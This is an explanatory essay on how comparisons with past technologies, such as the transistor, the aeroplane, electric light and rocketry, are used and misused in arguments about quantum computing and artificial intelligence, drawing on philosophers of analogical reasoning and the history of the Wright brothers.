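# Historical comparisons in arguments about new kinds of computing: flight, the transistor, electricity and others

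## How an argument from a past technology works

People who argue that a new kind of computing will change the world often point to an older technology that did. The aeroplane, the transistor and electricity are the usual choices, and most of the arguments are about quantum computing or artificial intelligence.

The transistor, the tiny electronic switch in every modern chip, has been used for both. SciTechDaily's *Quantum Tech Hits Its "Transistor Moment," Scientists Say* quotes David Awschalom, a University of Chicago physicist and lead author of a survey of quantum hardware in the journal *Science*, calling the present moment in quantum technology "reminiscent of the transistor's earliest days". He argued that physicists already have the basic concepts and working systems, and now need to work together to reach a useful scale. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations*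 (2025) that AI "may turn out to be like the transistor economically". He meant that it would be a big discovery that scales well, reaches almost every corner of the economy and spreads its gains widely.

Awschalom is talking about how a device develops, and Altman about who ends up with the gains. Proving one of them right would not support the other.

### Quantum computers and large language models

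An ordinary digital computer, called a classical computer, works on bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer works on qubits, each of which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Describing *n* qubits together takes 2ⁿ numbers, one for every string of *n* zeros and ones, and a single operation can change all of them. But reading the qubits yields only one string, at random, with probabilities determined by those numbers, so a quantum computer can't simply try every answer in parallel and read out the right one. A quantum algorithm has to arrange the operations so that the numbers for wrong answers cancel and those for right answers add up. Researchers know how to do this for some problems, such as simulating molecules and factoring large integers, but not for most.

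Qubits are also fragile. Fortune (2024) attributes their errors to electromagnetic and other interference, and to how briefly they can hold a quantum state. Small error rates compound quickly. If each operation fails independently with probability *p*, a run of *N* operations finishes without error with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. For *p* = 0.001, that is about 37% for a thousand operations and about 1 in 22,000 for ten thousand.

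The remedy is error correction, which spreads the information of one "logical" qubit over many physical ones so that the machine can detect and undo faults without reading the information itself. In a blog post on its own experiments, Google describes this as the only route that researchers believe will lead to a large machine accurate enough for useful work. The extra qubits are also prone to errors, so the scheme helps only when the physical error rate *p* is below a threshold *p*ₜ. In the surface code, a widely used scheme, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to (*p*/*p*ₜ) raised to the power (*d* + 1)/2, where *d* measures the size of the patch of qubits. If *p* is half the threshold, the logical error rate halves with each step from *d* = 3 (17 qubits) to *d* = 5 (49 qubits) to *d* = 7 (97 qubits), whereas it doubles with each step if *p* is twice the threshold.

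Google reported in December 2024 that it had got below the threshold, and TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai* credits it as the first company to do so. Fault tolerance, which means correcting errors fast enough that a computation can run for as long as it needs, is still a long way off. It would let quantum computers, now limited to short experiments, run the long algorithms people want them for. Quanta Magazine's *Building a Quantum Computer, One Fragile Qubit at a Time* (2026) reported in August that no one yet knows which technology will power future quantum computers.

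A large language model is a program that runs on classical computers. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers. Its developers set those numbers by having the program predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and adjusting the numbers to reduce its errors. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions, writes software and carries out tasks.

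People compare quantum computing and AI to past technologies for different reasons. Peter Shor published a quantum method for factoring in 1994, when nobody had a machine to run it on, so people use history to guess whether the engineering will catch up with the theory. Language models became mass products while nobody had a theory that could predict what the next one would be able to do, so people use history to guess where a technology that already works is going.

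### The form of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the general pattern. A source case S, here the past technology, resembles a target case T, here the new technology, in certain known respects. S has some further feature Q, so T is inferred to have Q as well, or something like it, though this conclusion never follows with certainty.

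A fair statement of such an argument also lists the known differences. John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities the positive analogy, the known differences the negative analogy, and whatever nobody has yet checked in the target the neutral analogy. The further feature Q belongs to the neutral analogy.

Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, put all this into two columns in her 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science*. Her simplest example, which the philosopher Paul Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces, concerns someone wondering whether there are humans on the Moon. Earth and Moon are both spherical, Earth has an atmosphere and the Moon has none, Earth has humans, and the last cell holds a question mark. Awschalom's comparison fits the same layout, with one difference added that he does not mention in the remark:

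| Transistor in its early years (source case) | Quantum computer now (target case) |
|---|---|
| Physicists understand the principle | Physicists understand the principle |
| Working devices exist | Working devices exist |
| Universities, firms and governments cooperate | Universities, firms and governments cooperate |
| Each circuit pushes its signal back to a clean 0 or 1 | Qubits have no such built-in restoration |
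| Engineers went on to build vast, cheap, reliable machines | ? |

John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion somewhat more probable. But counting resemblances, such as the three matching rows, is hopeless as a method because nearly anything resembles nearly anything else in some respect. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent lines to do so.

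### What makes the inference strong or weak

Hesse improved on this by distinguishing horizontal from vertical relations in the table. Horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between the columns. Vertical relations hold between the features within a column, and she required them to be causal, meaning that the shared features must have something to do with why the source case has Q. The Moon's roundness doesn't support the argument for humans there, because roundness has nothing to do with why the Earth has them. Hesse also required some observable similarity between the cases, and she ruled out any argument in which the target is known to lack an essential feature of the source. The Moon's lack of an atmosphere defeats the argument for humans there because people need to breathe.

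In the transistor argument, the existence of working devices has some causal connection to vast, cheap, reliable machines, since nobody can scale up what doesn't exist. But much of the cause was the feature in the fourth row. Each circuit cleans up its signal, so errors don't accumulate along a chain of switches, and engineers could join millions of them together. That feature is part of the negative analogy, so the argument seems to fail under Hesse's rule.

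This reasoning seems too hasty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Hesse judged what is "essential" without regard to the conclusion at stake, and the transistor case supports that objection. The conclusion depends on errors staying under control as the machine grows. Transistors achieve this with little extra effort, while qubits might achieve it through error correction, which requires many extra qubits. Whether this difference in mechanism blocks the conclusion depends on whether error correction works at scale.

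In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the cognitive psychologist Dedre Gentner explains how people understand comparisons. She distinguishes attributes, which belong to one object (the sun is yellow), from relations, which hold between objects (the planet revolves around the sun). People who hear that an atom is like the solar system discard the attributes and try to keep the relations, but they keep only some of them. "More massive than" carries over to the nucleus and electron but "hotter than" doesn't, because only mass belongs to a connected system with attraction, distance and revolution. Gentner calls this preference for connected systems systematicity. The relations in such a system are connected by a higher-order relation, which takes other relations as its terms, such as "the attraction *causes* the revolving".

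The comparison between transistors and qubits relies on a loop in which better manufacturing puts more devices into a machine, more devices make it more capable, more capable machines attract more buyers, and the buyers pay for better manufacturing. On this account, it hardly matters that a transistor works at room temperature and some qubits need a refrigerator colder than outer space. The loop sounds just as plausible with "qubits" in place of "transistors", which is probably why the comparison feels deep. But changing the word doesn't show that more qubits make a machine more capable, and without good enough error correction they add more errors instead.

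The encyclopedia has a tidy example of the same failure. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might exist on Mars. Antarctica matches the frozen Mars of today more fully than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. Yet the warmer Mars was the better prospect for life, because cold works against it. A closer structural match made for a worse inference. (Gentner's 1983 theory is first of all an account of how people interpret analogies, and as that it survives the example. It is as a test of whether to believe them that it falls short.)

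Bartha's own account, in *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020), starts from the vertical relation, the connection in the source case between the shared features and Q. The argument must state this connection clearly, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same connection could hold in the target. To apply this test, one lists the critical factors, the features of the source that played an essential part in producing Q. At least one must have a known counterpart in the target, and none may be known to be absent from the target. A critical factor known to be absent is a critical disanalogy. Differences that played no part in producing Q do not affect the argument.

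Three factors were plausibly critical to the transistor's success. Adding transistors made a machine more capable without overwhelming it with errors. Manufacturers learned to make them in growing numbers at falling cost. Companies could also sell products such as hearing aids and portable radios long before anyone put a billion transistors on a chip. For quantum computers, Google's result of December 2024 is a small-scale counterpart to the first factor. The other two are still open. According to SciTechDaily, large chemistry simulations and other meaningful applications could require millions of physical qubits, with error performance far beyond what is viable today, and nobody knows whether interim products will pay for the development needed to get there. The unsettled choice of hardware looks less serious, since the transistor also went through several designs and materials in its first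 years.

So the argument passes: one critical factor has a partial counterpart and none is known to fail. But look at what it has passed. In Bartha's scheme a good analogical argument shows that its conclusion is a serious possibility, worth investigating. A sceptic could take some promising device that stalled, build the opposite argument and quite possibly pass as well. (Bartha also wrote the encyclopedia entry, so its verdicts on Hesse and Gentner come from the author of a rival theory. They seem right all the same, at least for comparisons between technologies.)

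John Norton, the philosopher Bartha is answering, would ask for more. He holds that an analogical inference gets its force from a fact that covers both cases. Galileo could infer mountains on the Moon from points of light ahead of the advancing sunrise, because light casts shadows there as it does on Earth. The transistor argument would need a fact something like "devices with settled physics and working prototypes usually go on to scale", and supporting it would mean counting the devices that did and the devices that didn't. Bartha replies that this standard rules out many respectable analogies, especially in mathematics, where people often find the general rule only afterwards. That is a fair reply for mathematics, but Norton's standard looks right for the claim that large quantum computers will *probably* arrive, because one success doesn't show how often such devices succeed.

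### Explaining, suggesting and justifying

In October 2019 Google announced that a quantum chip was faster than the best supercomputers at a calculation with almost no practical use. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told MIT Technology Review that the Wright brothers' first plane flew for only 12 seconds and had no practical application, but that it "showed the possibility that a plane could fly". People can use this comparison in three ways.

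One use of such a comparison is to explain. A reader may not see why anyone would celebrate a machine that produces random numbers. Comparing it to the first airplane flight makes clear that the event was a proof of concept, which showed that something could be done, whether or not it was useful. The explanation implies nothing about the machine's future, and it would be just as good if aviation had been abandoned in 1904.

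The sentence can also suggest a hypothesis. If duration separated the first flight from a useful aeroplane, perhaps it also separates the 2019 chip from a useful quantum computer. Pichai had just said that Google needed a fault-tolerant machine with more qubits, able to run for longer. Researchers can test such a hypothesis, and suggesting hypotheses is the use of comparisons with the best record in science. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, noted that points attract the fluid, admitted that he did not know whether they attract lightning, and called for the experiment. Such hypotheses sometimes fail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which succeeded for hydrogen but failed for atoms with more than one electron.

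Finally, someone can offer the sentence as a reason to believe that quantum computers will progress as aeroplanes did, from 12-second flights to ocean crossings. The comparison needs critical factors and covering facts only when it is used this way. Pichai's own words commit him to little beyond the explanation. In Google's *What our quantum computing milestone means*, he compared the same result with the first rocket to reach the edge of space, again as a sign of what was possible. According to textbook guidelines, several analogies that support the same conclusion strengthen it. But they add little when the speaker picked each one because it turned out well, since counting only the successes distorts the evidence, a problem known as a selection effect.

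A comparison used as a suggestion is easy to confuse with one used as a justification, because "plausible" has two senses. It can mean "worth looking into", which is enough for a suggestion, or "fairly likely", which a justification requires. An audience may hear "fairly likely" when the speaker meant only "worth looking into".

### Seven conclusions and the evidence for them

Comparisons with past technologies turn up in support of at least seven different conclusions.

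1. The new thing is possible. A working example settles this, and short of one, the physics does. An older invention can show only that people have sometimes been wrong about what was impossible.

2. It differs in kind from what came before. This is a question about how the machine works, and about how the cost of a task grows with its size on the new machine and on the old. The history of aviation has no bearing on it.

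3. A first demonstration matters. That depends on whether the demonstration already contained the hard part of the useful machine. William Oliver of MIT, one of Awschalom's co-authors, points out that the chips of the 1970s rated top marks for technological readiness in their day and could do very little by today's standards.

4. Use will follow by a certain date. Here one needs the lag, the time from first demonstration to a stated degree of practical use, in many cases and not just one. Storyboard18 quotes Pichai telling the BBC that quantum computing is perhaps where AI was five years ago, and that he therefore expects a very exciting phase in five years. AI has become the source case, and the inference holds only if the two fields move at the same speed. His 2019 estimate for practical applications, "a decade away", he gave separately from the Wright brothers, and rightly, since a 12-second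 flight contains no rate of progress.

5. Doubters can be discounted. Stories of experts who scoffed at a later success are no use without the experts who scoffed at failures. What matters is how often doubters of a given sort, with given reasons, turned out to be wrong.

6. Progress will come in a jump. Someone has to have measured performance for years before the supposed jump, or there is no trend to compare it with. A technology can look sudden to the public and lie exactly on its trend.

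7. The economy will be transformed. This takes evidence about prices, adoption and the further inventions that a technology prompts, as with electricity, and none of it follows from technical success. Altman's version also includes a claim about distribution. If the transistor's gains spread widely because many firms could make transistors and competition drove the price down, then the evidence to look for is how many firms can make a leading AI model, and what they are able to charge for it.

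## Birds, aeroplanes and the right route to machine intelligence

Birds flap their wings to fly, but aeroplanes don't. For more than half a century, AI researchers have pointed to this when someone objects that a machine can't think because it doesn't work like a brain. They have also concluded from it that researchers should look for the principles of thinking instead of copying the brain. The comparison answers the objection well but supports the advice less well, partly because the usual version of the history leaves out what the Wright brothers learned from birds.

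### The argument and its satires

In a 1968 passage from the *Journal of the ACM*, reproduced by AZ Quotes, the British computing pioneer Maurice Wilkes wrote that engineers who look to animals for ideas have usually been misled, citing the flying machine with flapping wings. Yazdani and Whitby's 1987 paper *Artificial Intelligence: building birds out of beer cans* is devoted to the reply to the objection. The beer cans come from the philosopher John Searle, who held that running a program could never by itself produce understanding. He pointed out that a computer could be built out of anything, even old beer cans, and found it absurd that beer cans should understand a story.

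Yazdani and Whitby compared intelligent objects with flying objects. Feathers and flapping once seemed essential to flight because every familiar flier had them. Aeroplanes showed that flight depends on lift, thrust and control, which a metal machine can supply. Neurons may be no more essential to intelligence than feathers are to flight, and may seem essential only because brains are the only clear examples of intelligence. Since aerodynamics covers both birds and aeroplanes, they proposed that AI should look for general laws of intelligence that cover both people and machines.

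The comparison with flight doesn't quite answer Searle, because it assumes that intelligence, like flight, is a matter of performance, which he disputed. Nobody doubts that a jumbo jet flies, because we can see it flying. But Searle could watch a machine do everything a clever person does and still say that it understood nothing. His objection hardly matters, though, to someone who only wants to know what machines will be able to do.

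In 1995 Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, used the comparison to criticise one of AI's founding ideas. Alan Turing had suggested in 1950 that a machine should try to pass for a person in typed conversation. Hayes and Ford likened this to asking aircraft designers for something indistinguishable from a bird. Aircraft fly at three times the speed of sound, but they doubted that one would ever land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea. They argued that a program built to pass Turing's test would have to hide its best abilities, such as fast arithmetic, and compared hiding them to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. Russell and Norvig make the same point in the *Introduction* to their standard AI textbook, where they note that no aeronautics text defines the field's goal as building machines that pigeons would mistake for other pigeons.

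That is a good argument against making the test a requirement, but it doesn't weaken the test as evidence of success. When the AI researcher Luc Steels used the aeroplane comparison against Turing in 2002, *Re: Defining Intelligence*, a mailing-list reply, pointed out that a machine indistinguishable from a bird would certainly be a flying machine.

Dresden Codak's *Artificial Flight and Other Myths*, a satire from 2009, makes the objections to machine intelligence sound especially foolish by having a bird apply them to flight. The bird, Roger Puffin, PhD, argues that artificial flight is a fantasy. He defines true flight as powered, feathered and flapping, which rules out bats and insects. A machine would have to pass the "Tern Test" by convincing an average bird that it was a bird too. Even then, he worries, it might be a hollow doll with only the appearance of flight, which is more or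 less Searle's objection to machine intelligence.

Alexey Guzey published a later satire in 2022, writing parts of it with GPT-3, an early large language model. His narrator complains that the plane he flew on was loud and cramped. He concludes that birds who carry messages and cargo need not fear for their jobs, because no aircraft has ever thrown a live goat off a cliff and eaten it, as an eagle can. Guzey is mocking a different objection, that AI can't matter much while people still beat it at many tasks. Aeroplanes transformed war and trade even though they still can't do everything birds can.

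Both satires rely on readers knowing that aeroplanes worked. If Dr Puffin had reviewed one of the flapping machines of the 1890s, he could have used the same bad arguments and correctly concluded that it would not carry anyone. So the comparison refutes only the inference from "brains do it this way" to "only something built this way can do it". It doesn't show whether a given AI design is like the aeroplane or the flapping machine, or establish that intelligence has general laws that someone could discover. Banerjee (2025) defends the comparison in *When Planes Fly Better than Birds* but admits that it may mislead here, because flight obeys well-understood physical laws, while intelligence depends more on goals, values and context.

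### What the Wrights took from birds and what they measured

According to Russell and Norvig, artificial flight succeeded when the Wright brothers and others "stopped imitating birds" and took up wind tunnels and aerodynamics. The wind tunnel certainly mattered, but the break with birds was less complete than that.

Observing birds led to the idea that let designers give up flapping. *The Invention of the Airplane*, by Bradshaw and Lienert, recounts that the Englishman George Cayley noticed in 1799 that a bird's wing both lifts and propels, and showed that a fixed wing and a propeller could do these jobs separately. Doing both with one wing is much harder than it looks. The University of Houston notes that engineers first managed it in the helicopter, a generation after the Wrights.

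Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer, modelled his wings on birds and wrote *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*. His death in a crash in 1896 set the Wrights thinking about flight, according to Invention & Technology's *The Wright Brothers How They Flew*, and they began their own designs from his tables of lift. Hayes and Ford say that nobody discovered the airfoil, the curved wing section that produces lift, by studying nature. Lilienthal's work seems to contradict this, but they are probably right that people understood a gull's wing properly only after experimenting with artificial ones.

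The Wrights also got a hint about control from birds. Wilbur had watched them twist their wings to keep their balance. According to O'Reilly's *The Wright Brothers Versus the Wrong Brothers*, he saw how a machine might do the same while idly twisting a long cardboard box that had held a bicycle inner tube. In 1899 the brothers built a biplane kite with a five-foot span and found that they could stop it rolling by twisting its wings with cords.

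Other builders had neglected this problem. Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, spent £20,000 on a four-ton steam-powered aircraft that rose two feet off its track in 1894, broke a guard rail and never ran again. It had enough lift and power to leave the ground, but a machine that can't correct a roll or a dive is dangerous to its pilot once it is in the air. Copying birds didn't help either. Early builders left off the vertical tail because birds don't have one, but a bird can do without it only because it keeps adjusting its wings and body in flight.

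With roll control apparently solved, the Wrights turned to lift. In their day designers calculated it with the formula

L = k × V² × S × C

where *V* is the speed of the air, *S* the area of the wing, *C* a number for its shape and angle, and *k* a constant for air. The brothers flew their gliders of 1900 and 1901 mostly as unmanned kites, with a spring balance to measure the pull, and got far less lift than the formula promised. The accepted value of *k*, 0.005 in pounds, miles per hour and square feet, was part of the trouble. Their own measurements put it near 0.0033, which takes away a third of the expected lift. On the way home in 1901 Wilbur told Orville that nobody would fly for fifty years.

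That autumn they built three instruments to compare wings without building gliders. They used the last, a wind tunnel, to measure the lift and drag of about fifty wing shapes in three weeks. They applied the results to their 1902 glider, the first successful aircraft that a pilot could control about all three axes. They then worked out that a propeller is a wing moving in a circle, tested propeller shapes in the tunnel, and had their powered machine ready for December 1903. In a letter that Shapell quotes, Orville later called the gliding at Kitty Hawk the "laboratory work" behind the powered machine.

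Bradshaw and Lienert think the Wright brothers, two bicycle makers, overtook other inventors because they worked on lift, thrust and control separately, so they could learn about one of the three from each test. Most inventors built a whole aircraft, tried it, and built another, and they could learn little from a failed flight about which feature was to blame. Bradshaw and Lienert counted the options that early designers had tried for just nine features, such as the number of wings and the position of the tail, and multiplied them to get 12,960,000 possible designs. Of 39 craft that other inventors tested before 1906, only four flew farther than 300 feet, while the Wrights were flying 24 miles by 1905.

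The explanation is convincing, though it rests on a single pair of inventors and on knowing that they succeeded. It also corrects the popular moral that the Wrights succeeded where others had rushed to build on incomplete theory. Whitby (1997) draws this moral in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, which revisits the argument of the 1987 paper. Bradshaw and Lienert point out that the Wrights had little aerodynamic theory either, but their measurements were good enough to succeed without it. They had to try fifty wings because they couldn't calculate the best one, and the mathematics arrived after the aeroplane was already practical.

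### Copy the principle or ignore the model

People on opposite sides of a dispute about AI can use this history. One side says that the Wrights copied the principle of the bird's wing and left out the feathers, so AI researchers should take the principle of the brain and leave out the biology. The other says that the Wrights got ahead by measuring and calculating, with no bird in the final sums, so AI researchers can ignore the brain. (They might add that the hot-air balloon carried people in 1783 and owed nothing to birds at all.)

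Neural networks fit the first reading. Early researchers took from neuroscience the idea of many simple units whose connections change with experience. They simplified the units drastically, and later designers added components with no known counterpart in the brain. One could compare the result to an aeroplane wing, but a sceptic could as easily compare the network of simple units to flapping and say it is a conspicuous feature of brains that has little to do with why they work. Settling the question would require knowing which features of the brain make intelligence possible, and we can't learn that from the history of aviation.

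Hayes and Ford explain that when people knew almost nothing about flight, it made sense to copy as much of the bird as possible and find out which parts mattered. Even the beak might have been needed for stability. On this view, imitation is a stage of research that ends once someone has identified the functions and can test them one at a time. Cayley had done this for flight a century before the Wrights. Nobody has done it for intelligence in a way the field accepts, so the advice to stop imitating may come too early.

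Large language models make the advice look even odder, because imitation has proved a much better route than the flight argument suggested. The models don't copy the brain's mechanism in any detail, which fits the aeroplane story. But they learn by predicting text that people wrote, so they imitate human output on an enormous scale. The textbook joke about pigeons was aimed at that kind of imitation, which has turned out to be one of the most productive approaches anyone has tried in AI. Whitby thought in 1997 that a machine would probably never pass the Turing test in full, and Hayes and Ford suspected that human conversation might always be beyond computers. Language models may not pass every version of the test, but they now hold typed conversations that many people can't tell from a human's.

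Bradshaw and Lienert's own advice to AI has fared no better. They suggested that designers of speech recognition programs follow the Wrights and split the task into functions, with a separate module for each. The field has instead largely moved to single networks trained on the whole task. Their reasoning was sound for gliders, because a short flight didn't reveal which part had failed. But when a neural network is trained, an algorithm works out how much each adjustable number contributed to the error. Designers who tested complete gliders had no such detailed feedback, so the main reason for splitting up the task is much weaker for neural networks.

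### Resemblance as a reason

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist best known for his warnings about the technology, attacked this kind of reasoning by analogy in 2008. He compared people who hoped neural networks would become intelligent because brains are also networks to an alchemist who coats lead with yellow lemon glaze because gold is yellow. The artificial networks of the time had little in common with living neurons except a web-like structure, and he saw no reason to think that this structure made brains intelligent. He suggested that the intelligence might instead come from evolution's long selection of designs, with neurons merely the material available.

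He suggested asking how shocked a person would be entitled to be if the conclusion turned out to be false. An astronomer who found Mercury in the orbit of Mars would be entitled to astonishment, because general relativity has passed very precise tests, but someone who expected house prices to rise because they hadn't fallen for twenty years would not. He also thought a builder should be able to explain how a machine works without referring to the thing it resembles. The Wrights could tell someone who had never seen a bird that their wings would hold the machine up by pushing air downwards. Someone who expects any computer that performs 10¹⁷ operations a second to be intelligent, because the brain's synapses perform about that many, has no such explanation.

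One of his readers asked whether this amounted to more than "prefer better analogies", since things that share fundamental features usually share others. Several defended analogies as a source of guesses, arguing that a would-be aviator who sees birds flap is right to try flapping, as long as he tests it. Another argued that a precise enough simulation of a bird would fly in simulated air, so a precise enough simulation of a brain should be intelligent, even if nobody understood how it worked. Someone replying to this granted that it would succeed eventually, but doubted that anyone had ever reproduced a useful biological function by copying neurons without understanding what the circuit did.

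The simulation argument seems to me the strongest of these in principle, because a perfect copy does not differ from the original in any way that could weaken the analogy. It does not support the neural networks people actually build, because they are nothing like perfect copies.

Neural networks have since become the basis of nearly every leading AI system. That doesn't make the argument from resemblance sound, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion, but it does suggest that the demand for an explanation is too strict a test for predicting which approach will succeed. Nobody could have met that demand for neural networks in 2008, and the developers of language models can meet it only in part today. Their evidence is more like the Wrights' tables. They have measured how prediction error falls as models and their training data grow, and they can use the resulting curves to estimate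 the next model's error, but not what it will be able to do.

### Trees, ladders and the Moon

Critics have used other comparisons to argue the opposite, that the present route will stop short despite its progress so far. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s on, likened its early successes to a monkey climbing a tree and claiming progress towards the Moon. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) called the mistake of treating a first success as a promise of eventual success the "first step fallacy", a name he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel.

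In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written in about 2020, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compared the AI of earlier decades to balloons, kites and gliders. He compared deep learning, the training of large neural networks, to the engine that made powered flight possible, and expected it to change the world as aviation had. But he compared achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which no winged aircraft can do, and said it would take something as different from deep learning as a rocket is from an aeroplane.

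Brooks adds that nobody knows how deep the "gravity well" is, meaning how hard the problem will be. In rocketry, a modest error about the size of the problem can make the difference between a hard project and a hopeless one. A rocket's starting mass divided by its final mass must equal e^(*v*/*u*), where *v* is the speed it has to gain and *u* is its exhaust speed. Reaching low Earth orbit takes about 7.9 km/s and good chemical engines have an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s, so the ratio is about 6, ignoring air resistance. On a planet of the same density and twice the diameter, the orbital speed would double and the ratio would rise to about 36.

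All these comparisons assume a limit, and in the source cases the reason for it is obvious, since trees stop growing and wings need air. An argument about AI needs an equivalent reason, and Brooks doesn't give one. He acknowledges that he started with his beliefs and then found an analogy to fit them. He also says that nobody knows what the technology of human-level intelligence will look like, but that it is surely beyond the reach of present technology. It is hard to see how he can be sure of the second claim if the first is true.

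Dreyfus thought that human skill rests on unconscious know-how that nobody can write down as rules, and the AI of his day consisted largely of written rules. This was a serious argument against rule-based AI, which did run into trouble, but it has much less force against neural networks, which learn their skills from examples. His claims about more specific limits were riskier. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked his suggestion that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong, and robots have since played it.

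Measured progress in 2025 and 2026 provides limited evidence about the AI versions of the argument. Scores on hard tests of mathematics, programming and abstract puzzles kept climbing, in some cases until the test was too easy to be useful. This is evidence against a ceiling just above the systems of 2020, but it can't rule out a higher one, since a monkey climbing a tree also gains height steadily until it reaches the top. The tests also may not measure distance to the goal, because a system can get full marks on all of them while lacking something that none of them covers. Anyone who still expects a ceiling should say which ability the present kind of system will fail to acquire, and by when, so that others can check.

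A reader commenting on Brooks's post raises another difficulty. There is nothing useful between the Earth and the Moon, but there may be many useful machines between present AI and human-level intelligence, and their builders would learn something from each one. Some of these machines would only extend an approach that can't reach human-level intelligence, like a longer ladder to the Moon, but others might contribute to an approach that can.

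Jeremy O'Brien, co-founder of PsiQuantum, made the quantum computing version of this argument in a 2023 interview that McKinsey published as *Shooting for the moon*. He said that longer ladders can get you to the top of the Empire State Building, but getting to the Moon takes something completely different. The ladders stood for his rivals' plans to go from ten qubits to a hundred or a thousand, and the Moon stood for a machine with more than a million. TechRadar ran the remark as a quotation of the day in August 2026.

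Unlike Brooks, O'Brien had an independent argument for his ceiling. He told eeNews Europe's *CEO Interview* that useful quantum computing needs error correction, that error correction needs a million qubits, and that making a million qubits needs a leading chip factory. The first step is widely accepted, but the estimate in the second can change. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by PsiQuantum CEO Jeremy O'Brien* reports that experts now think far fewer than millions may be enough. The fewer qubits a useful machine needs, the more promising the approaches likened to ladders become. Google's error-corrected patches also improved as they grew, which is incremental progress on error correction, the problem at the centre of O'Brien's case. His comparison may still prove right if wiring, cooling or manufacturing stops such chips from growing much further, but that depends on the particular machines,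 and his rivals can find out by building bigger ones.

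## Different in kind or only faster

O'Brien's ladders stood for rival ways of building a quantum computer, but physicists more often use such pairs to explain how quantum computers differ from ordinary ones. In her TED talk *A beginner's guide to quantum computing*, the physicist Shohini Ghose (2018) said that a quantum computer isn't a more powerful version of today's machines, just as a light bulb isn't a more powerful candle. Nobody could make a light bulb by building better candles. In The Singju Post's transcript, she goes straight on to say that quantum computers could affect security, health care and the internet, "just like a light bulb transformed society".

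Others compare quantum and ordinary computers to different vehicles. Teiko Heinosaari of the University of Jyväskylä did so in a March 2025 speech that became VTT's *In the Computing World, a quantum computer is like a float plane*. Heinosaari compared an ordinary computer to a bicycle and a quantum computer to a float plane, which is fast but can land only where there is a lake. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, compares a quantum computer to the Space Shuttle in Hindustan Times' *Quantum computers promise mathematical superpowers* (July 2026). He says that no car can reach orbit, however advanced it is, but that nobody should take the children to school in a Shuttle. The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Computers Are Not Faster Than Conventional Computers* compares a quantum computer to a cargo ship and an ordinary one to a car.

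The quantum computer is the fast vehicle in one comparison and the slow one in another. Both comparisons can be apt, because "different in kind" has at least three meanings. It can mean that the new machine works on a different physical principle, that the resources a task needs grow differently as the task gets bigger, or that the machine can be used for things the old one never could. Ghose started with the physical principle and ended with the uses, but a different principle doesn't imply new uses.

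### Candles, ships and transistors

Even the light bulb is less of a break in principle than it seems. A candle flame is yellow because it contains particles of soot that glow when hot, and the filament of an old-fashioned bulb also glows because it is hot. The new part was the source of the heat, an electric current instead of burning wax. (An LED, which makes light without a hot object, is a more radical departure, and most people who switched to LEDs noticed only the smaller bill.)

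Electric light was better than candlelight by a large constant factor. A candle gives about 12 lumens, the standard unit of light output, and a 60-watt bulb about 800, so one bulb replaces about 65 candles. But twice the light still takes twice as many bulbs, just as it once took twice as many candles. Electric light also had some new uses, such as lighting under water or in flour mills, where a flame could ignite the dust.

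An aeroplane and a ship differ more in principle. A ship floats because it pushes aside its own weight of water, while an aeroplane has to keep moving to stay up. Yet the travel time of each grows in proportion to the distance. A fast liner does about 30 knots and a jet about 480, so the jet is 16 times faster on a journey of any length. That constant factor was enough for jets to take nearly all the passengers from the Atlantic liners. Aeroplanes could also cross continents, which ships can't, but ships continued to carry iron ore.

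A new algorithm can change how fast the number of steps grows with the size of a problem, even on the same computer. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, a method for splitting a signal into its frequencies. The obvious method takes about *n*² steps for *n* measurements, and theirs takes about *n* log₂ *n*. For a million measurements, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

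The transistor works on a different principle from the vacuum tube it replaced, but a program that took *n*² steps on an input of size *n* with tubes still took *n*² steps with transistors. Judged by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, the transistor was "only faster", as well as smaller and cheaper, yet few inventions have had more new uses.

For some purposes a constant-factor speedup is enough. Stewart Peterson, who says he works on fusion, gave an example in the comments on Aaronson's July 2026 blog post *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*. He wrote that if quantum computing research let him solve his equations ten million times faster, he would deliver a fusion reactor in 90 days. He later admitted that he had no reason to expect this speedup from a quantum algorithm, and said he would be just as happy to get it from a by-product of the engineering, such as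 a faster optical chip.

### How the cost grows

When experts call quantum computers different in kind, they are usually referring to how running time grows with the size of the problem. In a column for Quanta Magazine (2021), Aaronson wrote that people often ask him whether a quantum computer will be a million or a billion times faster. He thinks the question misses the point, which is how the running time scales.

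The difference between a new kind of computer and a faster one can be stated precisely. Computers made of gears, vacuum tubes or silicon can all imitate one another, with the number of steps growing by no more than a fixed power. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, an ordinary computer could simulate any physical process with a similarly modest slowdown. A large quantum computer would apparently be the first exception. The obvious way to imitate *n* qubits is to keep track of all 2ⁿ numbers that describe them. At 16 bytes per number, this takes about 18 petabytes of memory for 50 qubits, and each further qubit doubles it. Aaronson says his main goal has always been to find out whether the thesis is true.

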